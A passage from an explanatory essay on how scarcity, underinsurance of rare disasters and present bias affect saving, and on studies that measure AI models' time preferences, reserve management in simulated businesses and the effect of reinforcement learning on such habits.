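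Payday changes how much cash people actually have. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* that the mental load on poor people increases as payday approaches. But economists who randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed before or after payday found that the two groups performed no differently on cognitive tests and were about equally willing to take risks.

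People still waiting for their pay did seem more present-biased when choosing between sums of money, but not when choosing when to do some work. As in the earlier experiments with money, the choices about money may reflect difficulty borrowing rather than present bias. The lack of an effect on thinking doesn't contradict the results from the farmers, because waiting a few days for wages is a much milder shortage than waiting months for a harvest.

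Kaur, Mullainathan, Oh and Schilbach randomly chose some low-income Indian workers, who earned a fixed amount for each item they made, to receive part of their wages early. The early payment wasn't extra money, but these workers then produced more and made fewer careless mistakes, and the gains were largest among the poorer ones. This is good evidence that relieving a shortage can free up attention, though again it concerns work and not saving.

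The idea that serious money problems use up mental capacity is therefore plausible and has some good evidence. Tunneling has much less support. People who are short of money pay more attention to it, but the experiments haven't established that this makes them neglect the future.

### When shortage becomes a trap

Reduced bandwidth could keep a household poor only under certain conditions. Suppose a household can normally save 50 a month, but whenever its reserve is below 300, the strain leads it to forget bills and pay unnecessary fees.

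| Effect of having less than 300 | Monthly change in the reserve | Time to build a reserve of 300 from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | +50 | 6 months |
| Mistakes that cost 20 a month | +30 | 10 months |
| Mistakes that cost 60 a month | −10 | Never |
| Careful shopping that saves 10 a month | +60 | 5 months |

The household is trapped only if its mistakes cost more than it could otherwise save. If they cost 20 a month, it still saves, but more slowly. If they cost 60, a single gift of 300 would let it start saving again, although a large bill could push it back below the threshold. A bill of 400 would do this to a household with 600, but not to one with 700.

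The same trap can arise without a loss of attention. A household may remember a bill but incur a late fee because it doesn't have the cash to pay on time. So we can't infer that poverty reduces bandwidth just because poor households tend to stay poor. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that their reading of the blueberry game may apply to real poverty, since poor people more often face the choice to borrow at high rates. A reminder would help a household that forgets its bills, but one that can't pay them needs money or cheaper credit.

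Even when scarcity reduces bandwidth, it won't necessarily reduce saving. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* describes the theory's prediction that people with less bandwidth discount the future more and are more averse to risk. Impatience lowers saving, but greater risk aversion can raise it. In the worked example, where tomorrow's income is 50 or 150, raising a patient saver's relative risk aversion from 1 to 3 increases her saving from 11.2 to about 17.

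Shortage can also make people more careful, as in the last row of the table. Suppose a shopper would cross town to save $50 on a $300 tablet but not on a $1,000 one, even though the $50 would buy the same things either way. Someone short of money is more likely to think about what else she could buy with the $50, and so to make the same choice both times. Studies cited by tho Pesch and colleagues found that people under scarcity remember prices better and are less influenced by how a choice is presented. But the evidence on consistent choices is mixed, and FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value* lists one successful and one failed replication.

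A household short of money may shop carefully for groceries and still forget to pay its insurance bill. The shortage then makes it poorer only if missing the bill costs more than the household saves on groceries.

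## Neglect of rare disasters and underinsurance

A household that has paid every bill on time for decades can still lose most of its wealth in a single flood. Reserves and insurance matter most for rare but very large losses like this. Many people have little protection against them, perhaps partly because they treat a small probability as zero.

### A one-in-a-hundred loss

Suppose the patient saver with logarithmic utility earns 100 today. Tomorrow she will earn 100 again, unless a disaster with a 1% chance of happening cuts her income to 10. Her best choice of s satisfies

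1/(100 − s) = 0.99/(100 + s) + 0.01/(10 + s)

and she saves about 3.3. If she plans on her average income, 99.1, she saves about 0.5. If she rounds 1% down to zero, she saves nothing.

Saving is an inefficient way to prepare for such a rare event, because most of the time she won't need the money. Insurance pays out only in the disaster. A fair premium, which equals the average payout, would be 1% of 90, or 0.9.

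| What she does | Spends today | Spends tomorrow, no disaster | Spends tomorrow, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the risk | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Saves 3.3 | 96.7 | 103.3 | 13.3 |
| Buys fair insurance | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |

By the measure used earlier for saving rules, ignoring the risk is as bad as losing 0.07% of her spending if saving was her only way to prepare, and 0.7% if she could have bought fair insurance. She would pay up to about 2.1 for full cover, more than twice the fair premium. With full cover, she no longer needs a reserve for the disaster, so a small reserve can be sensible for someone with good insurance.

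### How many people buy disaster insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, so in 1968 the federal government created a heavily subsidised flood insurance programme. Few people bought it. When a flood struck Rapid City, South Dakota, in June 1972, only 29 policies were in force there (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, *Limited Knowledge and Insurance Protection*, 1977). Pennsylvania had 683 policies before Tropical Storm Agnes, the costliest disaster in American history at the time.

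Private companies had sold earthquake insurance in California since 1916. Insuring a wooden house cost 11 to 23 cents a year per $100 of coverage, or $44 to $92 for a $40,000 house. Few homeowners bought it, even when insurers ran a sales campaign after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971.

Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,066 in earthquake-prone parts of California. They concluded that people would buy cover voluntarily only if they thought a disaster was likely enough to make the hazard "a problem worthy of attention". Two decades later, Kunreuther said this still held, according to the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997). Most people were reluctant to insure because they believed disasters wouldn't happen to them.

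In 1973, Congress made flood insurance a condition of many mortgages in flood-prone areas, but coverage is still low. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, estimates that about 4% of homeowners have flood insurance (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The government programme had 4.55 million policies in May 2026, and private insurers had another 643,467. Fewer than 1% of households had cover in some of the communities that recent floods hit hardest, according to *Record 2025 US Flooding Highlights Urgent Need for Flood Insurance*, a release from the insurance industry body Triple-I.

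Many homes are unlikely to flood, so these figures don't show that 96% of homeowners are making a mistake. People in areas with a serious flood risk provide better evidence.

### Flood insurance below cost

*Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2021) studies single-family homes in high-risk flood zones along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2017. On average, the government charged about two thirds of what it paid out in claims, a subsidy worth about $450 a year. Risk-averse owners should want insurance on these terms, but fewer than 60% of owners bought it, and some of those probably did so only because their mortgage lender required it.

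From 2013, Congress raised premiums for older houses in these zones but not for houses built to newer standards, which require higher foundations. Wagner compared the two groups and estimated that a 10% rise in price reduces the number of buyers by about 2.5%. Extending this pattern, she estimated that only about half of owners would buy insurance at a price equal to the average payout.

Owners who don't buy flood insurance might know that their homes are safer than average. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) find strong evidence that riskier homes are more likely to be insured, because the government doesn't use all the available information about flood risk. Wagner also finds that owners of houses on raised foundations, which suffer less damage, are less likely to buy insurance. But after accounting for this difference, she finds no sign that uninsured owners privately know that their risk is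 lower.

A more serious doubt is how much the result depends on Hurricane Katrina. Without claims from the 2005 storm, the average premium would be about equal to the average payout, and the gap between what owners are willing to pay and what they could expect to receive would be about 45% smaller. Owners may not account for catastrophes of this size. But 17 years is a short time for measuring how often such storms occur, and a record that includes Katrina may overstate the risk.

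### Reasons for going without

Someone who expects government aid after a disaster may rationally choose not to insure. If aid raised the saver's income in the disaster from 10 to 50, the best amount for her to save would fall from 3.3 to 0.5.

After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the average federal grant to a household was $4,400, while the average flood insurance payout was $117,000. Wagner calculates that grants would have to average $54,000 to explain the low demand for insurance, but the maximum grant was $33,000. Surveyed homeowners expected aid to cover only about a tenth of their losses, which is roughly what they would get.

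Even this much aid can reduce reserves. If it covers a tenth of the loss in the worked example, the saver puts aside 1.9 instead of 3.3. She would still pay up to 1.6 for insurance that pays out 0.8 on average, so aid gives her a good reason to save less but not to go uninsured.

Debt can also limit what an owner has to lose. Suppose a flood would do $60,000 of damage to a $200,000 house. An owner without a mortgage would lose the full $60,000. An owner who owes $190,000 could stop paying and let the lender take the house. She would lose her $10,000 of equity, have to move and damage her credit record, but she might still lose less than the owner without a mortgage.

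*Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* (2024) found that insurance take-up rose and fell with owners' equity during the US housing boom and bust, as this explanation predicts. Wagner doubts that it is the main reason for low coverage, because about 45% of homeowners in the areas she studied had no mortgage. The explanation could still account for much of the low demand among heavily indebted owners.

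Some households may be unable to afford insurance. Wagner thinks this is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since incomes in high-risk flood zones are generally above average and premiums are only about 1% of median household income. But people short of cash may reasonably pay this month's rent before insuring against a flood that will probably not happen this year. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, Californians also gave cost as their main reason for not protecting their homes against earthquakes. According to the Cato Institute, most thought the measures were too expensive for the expected benefit.

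Mistaken beliefs seem to matter more. In surveys that Wagner cites, about 40% of people in high-risk flood zones were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade, and 60% to 70% of coastal homeowners underestimated their risk compared with official models. Reinsurance News reports a 2023 survey in which 64% of American homeowners thought their property wasn't at risk of flooding, though many of them may have been right.

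Optimism could produce such beliefs even in people who know the average risk. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) cites research in which most people considered themselves better drivers than average and less likely than average to be hurt by the products they use. It points out that experience can encourage this optimism, since a careless driver makes trip after trip without an accident and takes this as proof of skill.

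People may also ignore any risk below some probability threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) show in *Ignoring Disaster* that even someone who weighs costs and benefits correctly might not insure if finding out the odds and the terms takes too much effort.

Suppose the saver spends $50,000 a year. Fair insurance against the 1% disaster is worth 0.7% of her spending, or $350 a year. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the insurance would be worth only about $35 a year. If finding a suitable policy takes $100 worth of effort each year, she should insure against the first risk and ignore the second.

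But a threshold can mislead someone who applies it one year at a time. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. A person who ignores every chance below 5% would dismiss the annual figure but take the 30-year figure seriously, although both describe the same risk.

### Insurance in the laboratory

If people ignore small probabilities, they should buy less insurance as a loss becomes rarer, even when the average loss stays the same. Standard theory predicts that they will buy more. The saver would pay up to 2.1 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 90, but only 0.94 to insure against a 9% chance of losing 10, even though both policies pay out 0.9 on average.

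Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) found in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones. In one task, described by Kunreuther and colleagues, participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns, which differed in the likelihood and size of the loss, and chose which draws to insure.

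A threshold would explain this result, but so would an unusual preference. If each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, a person would rather risk a large loss than accept a small certain one. She would be especially reluctant to insure against rare, large losses, even if she understood the odds perfectly.

Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, ran an experiment designed to avoid problems in the earlier ones and got the opposite result. With the average loss and the insurer's mark-up held constant, participants bought more insurance against the rarer losses. They concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, low probability can't be the only reason.

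Differences between people could reconcile these results. In an experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss, *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. A threshold may describe the first group well, but an average across both groups could show either too little insurance or too much.

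People can also insure too much against small losses. Insurers have to charge more than the average payout to cover their expenses. At a 40% mark-up, both policies in the example would cost 1.26. The saver should still insure against losing 90, since that policy is worth 2.1 to her, but not against losing 10, since she can absorb that loss herself and the policy is worth only 0.94. A household that buys a warranty for its washing machine but has no flood insurance may be making both mistakes.

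### What people learn from a flood

Demand for flood insurance rises after a flood, but the increase doesn't last. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance take-up in communities across the United States for 18 years. It rose by as much as 9% after a major flood, then declined, and after nine years the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The government doesn't raise an owner's premium after a flood, so a change in price can't explain this pattern. One more flood also adds little to what people could already have known, because most communities have decades of flood records.

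Suppose a town has had 5 floods in 50 years. A resident who uses the whole record estimates the yearly chance of a flood at 5/50, or 10%. If the town floods again the next year, her estimate rises only to 6/51, or 11.8%. Her neighbour moved in five years ago, had seen no floods before this one, and counts only the years he has lived there. The new flood raises his estimate from zero to 1/6, or 17%. After ten more years without a flood, it falls to 1/16, or about 6%.

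Gallagher simulated people who learned from the full 50-year flood record, but their take-up of flood insurance didn't rise and fall as actual take-up did. The actual pattern could arise because people forget earlier floods or because newcomers never experienced them. Take-up fell back faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers account for some of the decline.

Take-up also rose in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with places that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it was no larger where flood history closely resembled that of the flooded area. People in these communities don't seem to have worked out what the flood implied for their own homes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein offer the availability heuristic as an explanation. People using this heuristic judge an event as likely if examples come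 to mind easily.

The extra buyers weren't necessarily correcting a mistake. Gallagher notes that most owners pay premiums 30% to 40% above the official estimate of their expected damage, whereas Wagner's high-risk zones include many older houses with reduced premiums. Owners facing a ruinous loss should accept that mark-up, but those who could easily afford the repairs might reasonably refuse.

### Described and experienced risks

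People can learn about flood risk from a map or from years of living in a house, and these two ways of learning can lead them to opposite errors. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this with 100 students in Israel. Half of them read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could press each of two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see sample payoffs before making a choice that counted.

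| Option | Alternative | Chose the option after reading the odds | Chose the option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first choice resembles insurance, where a premium of 3 removes a risk with an average loss of 3.2. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss of 3, while most of those who learned by sampling took the risk. In general, students who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, and those who sampled, too little.

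Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student looked at only 15 payoffs across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the choice that resembled insurance, all 12 students who saw too few large losses took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13.

The same thing happens to people who learn about disasters from their own lives. If a disaster has a 1% chance in each period, about 37% of people (0.99¹⁰⁰) will go 100 periods without seeing one, another 37% will see exactly one, and the remaining 26% will see two or more. A person who judges the risk only by what she has seen could easily put it at zero, as could an AI system whose training data happen to contain no disasters.

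These errors cancel out in people's average estimate of the risk but not in their average saving. Suppose everyone in the worked example treats the frequency they have seen as the true probability.

| Periods of experience | Share who have never seen the disaster | Average estimate of its chance | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1% | 3.3 |

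Those who have seen too many disasters save too much, but not enough to offset those who save nothing. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is 5% saves 10.1, only about three times as much as someone who thinks it is 1%.

Longer experience may not fully solve the problem, because people also give more weight to what they saw recently. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so it can have too little influence even on someone who has seen it as often as its probability implies.

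A person who knows that her experience is limited might make the opposite mistake. After 20 periods without a disaster, she could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary normal period to the record. She would then estimate the chance of a disaster in the next period at 1/22, or about 4.5%, and save 9.5, nearly three times as much as she would if she knew the true odds.

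## How AI models trade present against future and manage reserves

Researchers have two main ways to measure how AI models weigh the present against the future. They ask a model to choose between sums of money at different dates, or they have it run a simulated business and track the business's cash. Nearly all of this work concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. A model's answers may not predict its actions well, just as people often don't save as they plan to.

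### Choices between sums of money

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a 27-question survey that psychologists use on people. Each question offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later. The answers yield a discount rate k, which makes a sum A that arrives after D days worth

A / (1 + kD)

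today. A higher k means less patience.

| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| People | 0.013 | $72 |

Alibaba's two Qwen models have about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On this survey, the models discounted the future five to eight times less steeply than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report three to eight times, but the threefold figure matches Qwen3-4B's answers when they told the model to play a heroin user. They tried this role because earlier researchers had used the survey to compare heroin patients with other people.

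They then repeated the questions with later sums of up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where each model switched between the two. Qwen3-4B's switching points implied a median k of 0.018 and an average of 0.076. Both are above the human figure, so the model looks less patient than people by this method, although it looked more patient by the earlier one.

Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-4B keep choosing "now" on more questions. The model had a switching point, where it changed from "now" to "later", on 26 of the 27 questions without reasoning but on only 10 with it. When reasoning, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing possible inflation. Its average discount rate, k, nevertheless fell to 0.043, which taken alone would suggest that reasoning had made it more patient. The average fell because it leaves out questions with no switching point.

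Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this present bias, but every question included an option to take money today, so the survey can't separate present bias from ordinary impatience. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to delay both payments, as Enke and colleagues did with people.

They also report "paradoxical patience" in Qwen3-8B, but only when the model reasoned step by step while playing a heroin user. It then chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, including one where it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Its reasoning was about recovering from addiction. Without the role, reasoning barely changed its average k, which was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.084 without. The result is better evidence of how the model plays a role than of how patient larger models are.

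The written reasoning often doesn't explain the choice either. Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but when the later sum rose to $925, the model, playing the same role, chose to wait. It gave almost identical arguments for taking the money today both times.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) found the opposite of the survey result. Every model tested discounted more steeply than people, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. The models and delays differed from the survey's, but the two results for Qwen3-4B show that a change of method alone could reverse the comparison.

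*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic discount curve, the usual shape for people, closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, while an exponential curve fitted badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size. The researchers take this to mean that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but hyperbolic discounting can be steep or shallow. If the discount parameter k is 0.5 a year, $100 in ten years is worth $17 today, and if k is 0.05, it is worth $67.

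People produce a similar curve when they struggle with a calculation that involves no delay. Difficulty with calculation seems a less likely explanation for the models' curve, because larger models usually calculate better and the pattern should then fade with size. Imitation of human choices fits the trend more easily. The study excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the finding doesn't extend to all models.

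### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on a problem with a right answer. Each model chose 960 times between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Many prompts gave a deadline, and when it was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

| Deadline | Right answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
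|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 0% | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages measure how often each model chose the ten-year payment. Only frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time at the first three deadlines. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version that answers without step-by-step reasoning, mostly picked whichever option was listed first. With a two-year deadline, all of its answers changed when the researchers swapped the order.

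Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models follow a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. Some smaller Claude models did start choosing by position at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But Opus 4.7 behaved just as a model that worked out the answer properly would have. Moving the larger payment to year three would help separate the two explanations, because the crude rule would then give the wrong answer for a five-year deadline.

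### When an answer counts as a preference

Some prompts gave no deadline, so the models were free to choose either payment.

| Model | Chose the ten-year payment when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Haiku's average of 62% comes from a strong tendency to pick the second option, not from mild patience. A model that prefers one of two payments should still choose it after changes that don't affect the payments, such as reversing their order. By that standard, Haiku has no measurable preference here, but Opus 4.7 does.

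A preference should also respond to changes that do matter. GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000. Waiting for even the $100,000 doesn't take unusual patience, since it makes sense for anyone who discounts by less than about 18% a year.

A model's choices can be stable on one kind of question but not on another. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 consistently chose the later payment when there was no deadline, but chose based on the options' positions when there was one. People's answers also depend on wording, but researchers can also look at a household's card debt and savings to check what it wants. They have no such check for a model that only answers questions, so they should claim it has a preference only within the range of prompts where its answer holds.

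The model's trouble with deadlines doesn't seem to come from missing information, since its internal activity sorted time horizons from seconds to centuries. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a fixed set of numbers to that activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

An instruction can have a similar effect on some models. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then offered them small sums at different dates. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered.

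DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also shifted towards earlier payments when the prompt described a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future. Mazyaki and colleagues compare this shift to human present bias under stress. The shift could equally be caution, since someone who expects an emergency has good reason to want cash.

### Advice that builds a reserve and leaves it alone

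The most detailed evidence on saving is about the advice models give people. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking financial advice. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, in which each person followed GPT-5.2's advice every year through job losses, pay changes and market swings.

Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, but over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less. To reproduce the advice in a standard life-cycle model, Choukhmane and colleagues needed a yearly discount factor of 1.034. A factor above 1 means valuing the future more than the present. At 1.034, a unit of utility in ten years counts for about 40% more than one today. The factor was 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash.

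GPT-5.2 gave much worse advice about using the reserve. When people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and it recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, although they had enough savings to avoid this. The reserve therefore gave them little protection, whereas under the optimal plan their spending barely fell. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of assets or less, while the optimal withdrawal was almost never that small.

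Much of this looks like familiar human advice. Withdrawing 4% a year is a common rule among financial advisers, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Emergency funds and similar liquidity concerns appeared in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers, although only 6% of people had mentioned them. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest the high targets could be deliberate paternalism, since people tend to save less than advisers recommend.

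GPT-5.2's degree of patience also seems to depend on how the request is worded. With a structured prompt that supplied all the financial details and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the fitted discount factor fell to 0.99 and the advice made better use of savings after a job loss.

Older models made a mistake that would remove precautionary saving. *STEER-ME* (2025) tested models on textbook problems about spreading spending over time. Some wrong answers used a formula that suits linear utility, in which an extra dollar is worth the same however much one spends. Someone with linear utility has no reason to save more when income is riskier. This mistake accounted for 11.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 42.7% of GPT-4o's. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may no longer make it.

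### Running a simulated business

Tests in which a model runs a business come closer to showing what it does with money. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup for a year, choosing contracts and paying staff. Only three consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with the most, an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million. One common failure was taking on too much work at once.

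*CEO-Bench* (2026) lengthened the task to 500 days, and most of the leading models struggled to reach the end without going bankrupt. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast their cash under different scenarios.

A good plan can still end in bankruptcy, though. Suppose a firm can repeatedly bet on a project that has a 60% chance of tripling the money and otherwise loses it. If the firm bets everything three times in a row, it goes bankrupt 78% of the time but ends with 5.8 times its starting cash on average. If it bets only half its cash each time, it never goes bankrupt but ends with only 2.7 times its starting cash on average. An agent whose sole goal is the highest average final balance should bet everything. People would usually bet half, because losing everything hurts them more than doubling their money helps. The final balances in YC-Bench are therefore better evidence of mistakes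 than a count of bankruptcies.

A large final balance isn't evidence of hoarding either. *CEO Arena* (2026) had eight models run competing companies and scored each on its final cash plus the value of leftover stock, minus the company's starting value. An agent that accumulates cash in such a test is doing well at it.

Stock is a better place to look for hoarding, because holding too much of it costs money. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models each manage 20 vending machines for 180 days. The goal was to finish with the most cash and unexpired stock. New stock took three days to arrive, storage cost 0.03 yuan per item per day, and products expired after 30 or 90 days.

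Suppose a snack costs 2 yuan and sells for 4. An extra snack earns 2 yuan if it sells quickly and loses 2.90 if it sits in the warehouse until it expires after 30 days, so it is worth ordering only if the chance of selling it is above about 59%. An agent will lose money if it always orders more because demand is uncertain, or if it lets its machines run empty.

The five models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Four of them earned less than a program that followed a fixed restocking rule. Shi and colleagues found that the costs of stock and of visits to the machines reduced the gains the models made elsewhere, and that models struggled to manage their stock commitments. Either overstocking or badly timed visits would have this effect. The fixed rule isn't optimal, so the comparison shows that most of the models managed their reserves worse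 than a simple method could, but not how far they fell short of the best plan.

### Limits on context and computation

A language model's own limited resources include its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers measure this in tokens, or fragments of words. A long business simulation can fill the window, which might seem to explain an agent's failures.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. Each agent managed a single vending machine, and every model, including the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that broke down. Typically an agent misread its situation, such as by believing an order had already arrived, and then pursued something irrelevant or gave up. The breakdowns weren't directly related to the context window filling up, since progress generally stalled well after that point. This doesn't settle whether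 a model would behave differently if it knew its token budget was about to run out. To find out, researchers would need to compare runs that differ only in how many tokens the model believes it has left.

Agents may also have no reason to ration computation. In AutoVend, the cost of running the model didn't come out of the business's cash. The models ranked differently when Shi and colleagues divided each model's returns by that cost. In YC-Bench, GLM-5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at about one eleventh of the running cost. An agent that had to pay for its own computation might plan less, keep more cash, or both.

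### Telling caution from copied advice

A model might save because it repeats human advice, because someone instructed it to, or because it has weighed a risk. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing only the size of the risk in the worked example, where income is 100 today and averages 100 tomorrow.

| Why the model saves | Tomorrow is certain | Tomorrow is 90 or 110 | Tomorrow is 50 or 150 |
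|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats advice to save 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Follows an instruction to keep 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Saves more whenever a prompt mentions uncertainty | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Weighs the risk, with logarithmic utility | 0 | 0.5 | 11.2 |

Business simulations rarely compare how a model manages reserves under higher and lower risk. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) has 11 models manage a lending company's cash through 11 years of booms and recessions, and it records both the lowest and the final balance. But every trial uses the same set-up, with no safer version of the company for comparison.

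Choukhmane and colleagues come closest to measuring a response to risk. When a prompt mentioned economic conditions, typically worries about inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher than it did for otherwise similar people whose prompts didn't. A precautionary saver would respond this way, but so would a model that had only learned to link such worries with saving. The result can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table because the comparison didn't vary the size of the risk, only whether the prompt mentioned the economy.

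## Whether training removes human-like saving mistakes

A language model could pick up people's saving mistakes during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, just as GPT-5.2 seems to have picked up the advisers' 4% rule. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If agents that run out of money score badly, this should remove the habit of saving too little.

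### How a score can reward a reserve

Suppose an AI agent gets a budget of 100 for each project, and one project in five brings a surprise bill of 30. In nine attempts out of ten, the agent spends the whole budget on planned work. If a surprise bill comes, it can't pay and the project fails, so this approach succeeds 80% of the time. In the remaining attempts, the agent holds back 30 and does slightly rougher work. It can always pay the bill, and it succeeds 95% of the time.

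Under a simplified training rule, each round multiplies the odds that the agent holds money back by 95/80, or about 1.19. The share of attempts in which it does so rises from 10% to 78% after 20 rounds and 99% after 40. This works even if nobody explains to the agent why reserves are useful or knows that it had a bias.

But the agent has to try holding money back before training can reinforce saving. If it held money back in only one of every 10,000 attempts on average, there would be about a 90% chance that it never did so in 1,000 attempts. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already give. When each model gets a few tries at a problem, trained models often beat their base models, which are the versions before post-training. With many tries, the base models close much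 of the gap. *Select and Improve* (2026) also finds that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on what the base model has learned. This dependence is probably less of an obstacle for saving than for unfamiliar strategies, because human text is full of advice to keep an emergency fund.

### Evolution and markets select less directly

People also suffer when they run out of money, yet neither evolution nor markets have removed their saving mistakes. Evolution favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and someone who retires with no savings may have as many grandchildren as a careful saver. Credit cards and pensions are also too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them.

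Experience seems to reduce bias in markets, where feedback is faster. In 2003, the economist John List published an experiment in which he gave people at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he chose each person's souvenir at random, about half should have accepted. Inexperienced traders rarely did, as if owning a thing made it more valuable to them, while experienced traders swapped nearly half the time. A further test suggested that experience had reduced the bias rather than just driving biased traders out. Like the students who learned to save over simulated lifetimes, the experienced traders had practiced often and seen the results quickly, which people saving for a real retirement can't do.

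Markets can also take wealth from people who make mistakes, even if those people learn nothing. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that if people can trade claims on every possible event, wealth tends to move towards those who are more patient or have more accurate beliefs. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility and the same beliefs start with equal spending, but one has a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.90. Each year, the less patient trader's spending falls by about 5% relative to the other's, so after 50 years she spends about 7% as much.

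She is still alive and still impatient, though, and new impatient people come of age every year. Blume and Easley also found that the result can fail when people can't insure against everything. Mistaken beliefs may then lead a trader to save more and outlast one with accurate beliefs. Reinforcement learning is more direct than either process because it changes the agent's own behaviour and developers can choose what to reward, but it can remove only the mistakes that lower the reward.

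### What the score leaves out

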